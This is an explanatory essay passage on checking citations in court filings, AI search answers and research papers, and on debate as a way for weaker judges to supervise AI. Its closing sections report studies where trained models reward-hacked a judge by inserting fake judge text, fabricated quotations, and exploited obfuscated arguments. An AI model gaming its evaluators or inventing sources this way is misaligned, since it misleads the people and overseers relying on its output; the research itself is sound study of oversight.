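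A heavier penalty also has no effect on lawyers who believe their tool makes no mistakes, because they see no reason to check its work. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study (Pfefferkorn, 2025), reports that many of those caught did not understand that their tool could invent cases. Products made for lawyers may encourage this belief, but they also make mistakes. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, a paid research service.

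Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 50% were solo practices and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 cases, and about half of those involved ChatGPT.

These shares don't show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn had no figures for how many filings small firms make in total or how many of those involve AI. Still, a lawyer working alone often has no colleague to check a draft and may not be able to afford the best research databases. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives, which leave lawyers less time for checking.

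Some lawyers cite invented cases again after a warning. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised his state's supreme court that he wouldn't cite another made-up case. As one of the justices noted, he then cited more of them at the end of the next sentence. He seems to have filed the apology without reading it. Neither ignorance nor the profession's growing use of AI can explain the repeated mistake.

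Such people are rare. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The evidence fits a system that deters most lawyers, but not those who are overworked, misinformed or already in trouble.

### Does the case exist, and does it support the point?

Suppose a brief cites thirty decisions. If finding each one in a database takes a minute, a paralegal can confirm in half an hour that all thirty exist. Comparing a quotation with the original takes a little longer. A lawyer has to read and understand the relevant part of each decision to learn whether it supports the argument, which would take seven and a half hours at fifteen minutes each.

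Lawyers under pressure naturally stop checking after the first half hour. *Lawyers' bar journal article discussing their AI hallucination errors* reproduces a federal court's response to a lawyer who wrote, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." In the court's view, checking a case requires verifying that it contains the quotation or supports the point.

Even checking that a cited decision exists can go wrong. Lawyers identify a decision by its name and by the volume and page where it was published. An AI system may combine an invented name with a real volume and page, so a search by volume and page will find a different decision. Databases can also include invented decisions. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to his 2023 decision as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases,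 initially included the invented opinion's full text and added links to its citations, then corrected this within days.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI systems could do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. They gave several models search tools and asked them to find the errors in a test set of 390 items.

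GPT-5, a 2025 model, found the most errors, 84% overall. It caught 95% of quotations in which the researchers had swapped a word or two, 83% of misrepresented decisions and 53% of wrong page numbers. Most of the models found over 80% of nonexistent cases. But only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, working through Anthropic's coding tool, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. An ordinary brief contains far fewer errors than these excerpts did, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

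Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the models searched. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in it couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 66%. Page numbers often appear only in paid databases, which helps explain these errors. Canada has a free database that is close to complete for recent decisions, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably tell a litigant that checking required only "a simple search". But an American without a subscription may be unable to tell an invented case from an obscure one.

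The researchers also gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a careful lawyer had more to look up. Models have improved since, but even with fewer invented cases, lawyers would still have to do the slow work of confirming what the real ones say.

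### Rules that demand verification

Some courts now ask filers to vouch explicitly for their citations. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule is useful because it names two things filers can check, while Rule 11 refers only to a reasonable inquiry. Someone without a lawyer, who may never have heard that AI systems invent cases, is much more likely to understand the Florida rule.

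It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers what a decision means. The corrected Delaware brief cited a real decision and no longer included false quotations. A lawyer could argue that the citation was accurate, even though the decision did not support the point. A rule requiring filers to confirm that each authority supports the statement attached to it would cover such cases, but it would add many hours of work.

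Other courts have asked for more detail from people they already distrust. According to Ropes & Gray, after one litigant misused AI, a Delaware court required all of that person's later filings to name the AI tool and the passages it produced, and to confirm that a human had reviewed them. The Ninth Circuit required the firm it sanctioned to submit certifications for two years. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for everyone but declined to adopt it.

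The argument against a general rule is that lawyers already make this promise whenever they sign a filing, and a careless lawyer can sign a second promise just as easily. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks of AI and then file invented citations anyway.

Rules that apply only to AI-assisted filings have the same weakness as the Linux kernel's disclosure tag, because a court often can't tell whether anyone used AI. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer couldn't explain them and denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the citations came from. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, because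 a lawyer's duty to verify is the same with or without AI.

A filing rule could be more useful if it required something the court can test, such as a link from each citation to the decision in a recognised database. Software could then confirm that the decision exists, and the judge could open it. Attached copies would be weaker evidence, as ChatGPT's fake opinions in the Avianca case showed. Requiring links would be unfair to people without database subscriptions unless courts made their decisions freely available, which Liu and her colleagues recommend. Someone would still have to read the decision to check whether it supports the argument.

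## Citation requirements for AI answers and research papers

When a lawyer cites an invented case, the judge knows whom to punish because the lawyer signed the filing. No one signs most AI answers that come with citations, so readers decide for themselves how much to trust the links.

Suppose the AI system's market report states that the city has 412,000 residents and links to the national statistics office. The manager may believe the figure because statisticians with a reputation to protect published it, which resembles relying on a signer. The manager could also open the link and find the figure in half a minute, which is a correctness check. A citation therefore gives a claim some of the source's credibility and also makes the claim quicker to check.

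Unlike someone who signs a document, a cited source has not agreed to answer for what an AI system writes about it. A statistics office is responsible for its own table, but it bears no consequence if the system copies the figure for the wrong year.

### How an AI system comes to cite a source

Most assistants that cite web pages search before they answer. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI research tools, describe roughly these steps:

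1. The system searches for pages that are likely to help with the question.
2. It puts text from those pages into the model's prompt, alongside the question.
3. The model writes an answer and inserts citations to the pages that are supposed to support each statement.
4. The interface turns the citations into links.

These steps don't force the model to use only the retrieved pages, because it can also draw on what it learned in training. It also retrieves far more pages than it cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it collected an average of about 43 links per question and cited about four.

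"Deep research" systems, which write long reports, divide the work among several AI agents. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations get garbled as they pass between agents. In the three open-source systems they examined, agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while the other agents made them in 17% to 93%.

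In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three, about 85% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Roughly a third of these were claims that its inputs didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers tried telling the orchestrator to ignore uncited material, and giving it raw source extracts instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims that were properly supported by about five percentage points.

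A system can also write the answer first and add references afterwards. It splits the text into statements, searches for each one and links to a page that seems to support it. If it supplies references from memory instead, it may combine a real author's name with a plausible title and a well-known journal. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations.

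### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that are now standard. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an answer makes 10 statements and has 12 citations. Together, nine of the citations fully support six of the statements. The other three citations are attached to two statements they don't support, and the last two statements have no citations. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%.

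A system could do well on either measure alone without being much use. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, recall would be high and precision close to zero. If it cited only its safest statement, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. Neither measure tells a reader whether the statements are true. (When one citation supports half of a sentence and another supports the rest, both count towards precision.)

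### How often citations hold up

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from the search engines Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected that engines which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but included material with little relevance to the question.

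Later studies cover newer products. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited deep research agents in August 2025. Two other studies examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches from March and April 2026, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions in September 2026.

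| Systems | What had to provide the support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four search engines, 2023 | The statement's own citations | 51.5% of statements |
| Five deep research agents, 2025 | Each citation, for its own statement | 40–80% of citations |
| Google AI Overviews, trending searches, 2026 | Any page cited in the overview | 89% of claims |
| Google AI Overviews, health questions, 2026 | A page cited for that statement | 56.7% of cited statements |
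| Four chatbots, 2026 | The citation right after the claim | 30–46% of claims |

The two Google studies look contradictory, especially since Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in their health category. Google probably didn't get that much worse in five months. Most trending searches are a few words long, whereas half of the questions Agnoli and colleagues used had more than 30 words, and doctors had written detailed grading criteria for them. Xu's team also gave credit differently, accepting support from any page the overview cited, even if the link was beside a different sentence.

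That choice seems to matter a lot, since Amani and colleagues also found many claims whose supporting citation appeared elsewhere in the answer. The stricter measure is the relevant one for readers who click the link beside a sentence and expect to find the evidence there.

The 56.7% figure covers only statements that had a citation. A fifth of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims without one. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%), where a mistake could do more harm, than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

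Citation accuracy can also differ widely between one company's products. In the 2025 audit, 79% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode supported their statements, compared with 31% in its ordinary web search mode. An AI model judged the citations, and its judgments matched those of human annotators only moderately well, so small differences between systems in the audit mean little.

Specialised products have had similar trouble. In *Hallucination Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. UNC Law Library gives their error rates as 17% to 33%. An answer counted as an error if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The study tested 2024 versions, so the rates are a poor guide to what lawyers use now, but they show that retrieving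 real documents was not enough to prevent errors.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the market report states that rents in the city fell by 8% last year, and cites a web page.

A link in an AI answer may point to a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems, most of them from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed. Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to more recent data and found that only 1–2% of links were dead and unarchived.

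Dead links are the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

A cited page may also exist but not support the claim. Of the 98,020 claims that Xu and colleagues checked, 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages and 2.7% contradicted one of them. In another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. The combined 11% is probably too high, since the researchers didn't retrieve social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would be about 5%.

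In one case from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told her to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. The links to those pages could all have passed an automatic link test.

An AI answer may accurately cite a page that reports an 8% fall in rents, but the page itself may be wrong. Comparing the answer with its source can't reveal this. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how AI answers choose sources, cites a study in which 71% to 86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and topic. In another study, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if even half of those labels are right, some AI answers cite AI-generated pages.

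A well-cited answer can therefore still be inaccurate. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against the doctors' criteria and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. For some questions, the doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews answering those questions made that claim.

Finally, the page may be right but have played no part in the answer. The 8% may have come from the model's training, with a later step finding a page that agreed. This hardly matters if the manager only wants to confirm the rent figure, because the page supports it either way. It matters much more if the manager takes the links as a record of how the system reached its recommendation. A system that searches for pages supporting its answer can usually find some, even when most of the evidence contradicts it.

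Readers can't detect this from the answer, and researchers have little direct evidence on how common it is. The closest is from Amani and colleagues, who found that up to about 5% of cited links were missing from the search results and probably came from the model's memory. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages the system retrieved but did not cite. Another 15% to 20% or more had no support in any retrieved page. So the links are only a loose guide to what the model used. Testing whether a particular page mattered would require removing it and seeing whether the answer changed.

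### Whether readers open the links

Easy checks help only if somebody makes them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants and recorded how they used the references. The students engaged most with references on ChatGPT, where they clicked about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%, so they may have glanced at another 10% or so without clicking. Average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most systems. The sample is tiny, but these students had been asked to assess accuracy, and people who just want an answer probably click less.

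In the earlier example, three of the twelve citations were bad. At a 12% click rate, a reader would have about a 32% chance of opening at least one of the three (1 − 0.88³), and would then have to read enough of the page to notice the problem.

Links raise trust in AI answers even when nobody opens them. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults, showing some of them AI search answers with reference links and others answers without. The links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

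*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a less gloomy result. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The two findings may be compatible, because readers can see at a glance that a random citation looks irrelevant, while an invented one usually looks right. Participants also trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. A company that wants its assistant to seem reliable therefore gains little from adding more links, but could gain some trust from a single link even if nobody checks it.

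### Invented references in research papers

A research paper has citations and named authors who vouch for it. ICMJE and COPE bar AI systems from authorship and hold human authors responsible for any text that an AI tool produced. In its 2026 guidelines for one track, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, makes authors "fully responsible for all paper content, including text, figures, and references" and tells them to verify citations.

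Many references in research papers are to work that doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Until late 2022, a steady share matched nothing because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that share. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.2% of references on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers, to 1.9% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming that the trend up to August continued, they estimate there were 146,932 invented references across four collections in 2025.

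The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so catching a few fraudulent authors would not solve the problem. Papers by small teams and less experienced authors had more of them. Some cases are extreme. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Conferences have the same problem, even those whose authors and reviewers build these models:

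- NeurIPS 2025: at least 53 of 5,290 accepted papers contained fabricated citations, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies 100 of them.
- Three conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP): Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent.
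- SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education: confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

NeurIPS played down the errors in a statement to Fortune (2026), saying that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content and that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. This does happen. One reference in the computing education study had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong. The explanation is less plausible for the references Zhao's team counted, whose titles match no known paper. An invented reference may not affect a paper's results, but it shows that the authors never opened that source.

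Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85% of the invented references remained. On arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, an estimated 79% of invented references got past the moderators, who don't normally check reference lists.

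Checking that cited works exist is tedious but feasible. Suppose a conference accepts 5,000 papers with 40 references each. The automatic matching in Zhao's study left about 1.5% of references unmatched before a final search of Google Scholar. At that rate, the conference would have about 3,000 references to check, or 150 hours of work at three minutes each. Most would be false alarms. In the computing education study, the researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented.

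The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the references in papers accepted for its 2026 conference. Software flagged suspicious references in the final versions, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the sources didn't exist. They found over 100 affected papers and announced they would reject them, whether a person or an AI system had made up the references.

arXiv went further and penalised the authors. Anyone who submits a paper with unchecked AI output now risks a one-year suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a nonexistent paper or a leftover comment from the model. After the suspension, arXiv will take their papers only once another venue has accepted them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. For a physicist or computer scientist, that is a much heavier penalty than the few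 thousand dollars that most fined lawyers pay.

Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. If moderators keep missing four in five invented references, most careless authors will escape detection. Automatic matching could catch more of them with little effort, at least for now. However, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of invented references that already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a quick lookup may wrongly confirm that they exist.

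Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects authors from suspension over an honest mistake, but it also limits what the ban can deter. Zhao's team believes that citations of real papers for claims they don't make are more common than citations of invented papers, and harder to detect. Moderators could rarely prove that such a citation came from unchecked AI output, so an author who fears the ban can avoid most of the risk by confirming that every reference exists, without reading any of them.

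## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

In debate, a second AI system gains by finding mistakes in the first one's answer, so it has a reason to do the reading that careless authors skip. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, only has to decide which system is right.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on problems that people can't solve or assess unaided. In this zero-sum game, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that said the most useful true things.

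In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each side has made what should be its best reply, rather than every argument about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

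Debate was proposed mainly as a training method. A developer would run many debates and reward the winners, and the resulting system could then answer questions without an opponent, so its users would get answers that had not been debated. Debate can also be used to check a particular answer, and most experiments have tested it that way.

### Halving a 1,024-line calculation

Suppose the profit forecast in the market report comes from a calculation with 1,024 lines, each adding to or subtracting from a running total. One system, Alice, says the branch will make $310,000, and the other, Bob, says it will lose $45,000. The manager can check any single line but has no time to check them all.

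The manager asks both systems for the running total after line 512. If their totals differ, the debate moves to the first half, and if they match, it moves to the second. Either way, 512 lines remain in dispute, and each further question halves that number. After ten questions, only one line is left, say line 709, where Alice and Bob agree on the total before it and disagree on the total after it. The manager does that one sum, and whoever got it wrong loses.

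This works if at least one of them has calculated honestly. Suppose all of Bob's totals are correct. At every stage, Alice has the correct total at the start of the disputed stretch and a wrong one at its end, so she must go wrong somewhere inside it, though she can choose where. If the manager checked lines at random instead, he would have to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding a single bad line. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one question to the debate, so a calculation of about a million lines needs twenty.

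If both systems have miscalculated, the manager may catch one error and wrongly believe the other system. The manager must also be able to judge the final line in dispute. If line 709 depends on a guess about next year's rents, the manager can't tell who is right by checking the arithmetic. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

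### What debate can reach in theory

Irving and colleagues state the general result using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether a procedure is practical.

A polynomial-time judge who looks at one proposed solution can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With debate, the same kind of judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe many of these problems are outside NP. One example is perfect play in the board game Go with a limited number of turns. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move was the best one, but can count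 the score after two strong players finish the game.

The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can take the form of a game with alternating moves. If H is the judge's procedure and q is the question, Alice is right when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

If Alice is right, she has an opening statement that lets her answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, until the judge finds in her favour. If she is wrong, Bob has a winning reply to everything she says.

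The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies the procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate examines only one line of argument. The recommendation to open a branch may be such a conclusion. A debater could summarize the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of it, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure this gives the right answer in general.

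Their own experiment used handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit at the start, so part of debate's strength comes from making each side commit to an answer.

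### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor. The number is actually the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its divisors, which are generally much harder to find. He knows that one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false but not which one. If he has to pick one, he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

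The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The 1,024-line calculation avoided this problem only because Bob could work out every subtotal.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed a related weakness of the 2018 version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The honest debater in that version might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. An honest debater who has done the calculation then has what it needs to refute a false account of it.

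These debates also cover systems that act partly at random. In the original version, a dishonest debater could pick the random events so that every step looked plausible while the final outcome was extremely unlikely.

This approach works when someone can write the whole task as steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this list of steps can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own calculation is short. The debaters then have to break the problem into smaller claims, which brings back the difficulty with the prime number.

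The same three researchers changed Bob's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to name the false one. For the 600-digit number, he can answer 99.9% for every range, which fits his knowledge that one of the 1,000 claims is false. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is badly wrong. She can't find the range with the divisor either, and the claim about any other range is true, as Bob said it very probably was, so an argument that confuses them both no longer helps her.

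Some sound arguments may also fail. If the number were prime, a dishonest Bob could still answer 99.9% each time, and Alice would have to prove that he should have said 100%. The protocol therefore needs an honest prover to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities change slightly. Here, Alice would have to find another way to prove that the number is prime.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

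Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Debate's early successes came mainly when the debaters could read something the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a long text they hadn't seen, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Human judges in the 2024 study also did better than AI judges with every method.

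A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton covered tasks where the judge could see all the material, and debate had little or no advantage there. Some of the early gains probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise read.

Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right only half the time. Real assistants are usually right much more often than that, so beating consultancy in these experiments doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

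Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates instead of using existing models as they were. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to win brought no such gain.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and hid nothing from the judges. They recruited 507 people and gave each a true statement and a false one. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or only funded research and then gave up on the idea.

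Participants chose which of two statements they believed. Those assigned to debate chose again after reading three rounds in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in at most 100 words a turn. The researchers gave AI judges the same task.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
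| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant, but that group happened to start below 50%, so some of the gain may come from people who had guessed wrong and then guessed again. The debate and consultancy groups finished only nine points apart. The percentages imply about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, so a gap of that size could easily be luck.

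The weighted vote counted confident judges more heavily. Carro and colleagues calculated it from answers they had already collected, so it isn't an independent test. People who read a debate and judged it alone, or before discussing it with others, were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 74% for those among them who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A manager who used debate this way could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Letting participants discuss the debate didn't help.

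The AI judges began with much more knowledge, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse with both methods, although its decline after debate was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B performed at about chance after reading the arguments. One debater always had to defend a false statement, and listening to that debater can mislead a judge who already knows the answer but can't help it. The researchers wrote the statements and no subject experts verified them, so a few of the "errors" may be disputable.

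### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic first said whether it agreed with the proposer and gave its reasons. The consultancy version had no critic. No model was forced to defend a false answer in either version.

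Macro-F1, the measure used to score the judges, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
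| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct solutions stayed roughly the same. The drop matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

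Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested what the critic said. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge should work out what the program does with an empty list. In the two pairings where debate did not help, judges treated the critic's objection as testimony and checked much less themselves once the critic had spoken.

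Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and says that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. Someone who wants to use debate today could therefore run a small trial on problems with known answers, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

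A single critique achieved nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The PSPACE theorem depends on long chains of replies, so the mechanism behind it explains little of these gains, which look more like the benefit of a good second reader. However, nobody had trained these models to debate, and trained ones might make better use of a rebuttal.

### Debaters that exploit the judge

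Rewarding a system for winning a debate also rewards it for fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They knew the answers but used them only to measure results. They trained one Gemini model to play both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who argued that her solution was wrong. A smaller Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

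When Alice trained without an opponent, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert text made to look like it came from the judge or from Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob as an opponent, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

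The researchers got this result only after limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, they grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers add some kind of limit to debate training.

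Bob's instructions had little effect on how he ended up behaving. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but he learned to nitpick because he was rewarded more for winning. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

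In another test, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly, even though a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A debater may know the truth but be unable to convince a weaker judge of it, which is a problem for the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

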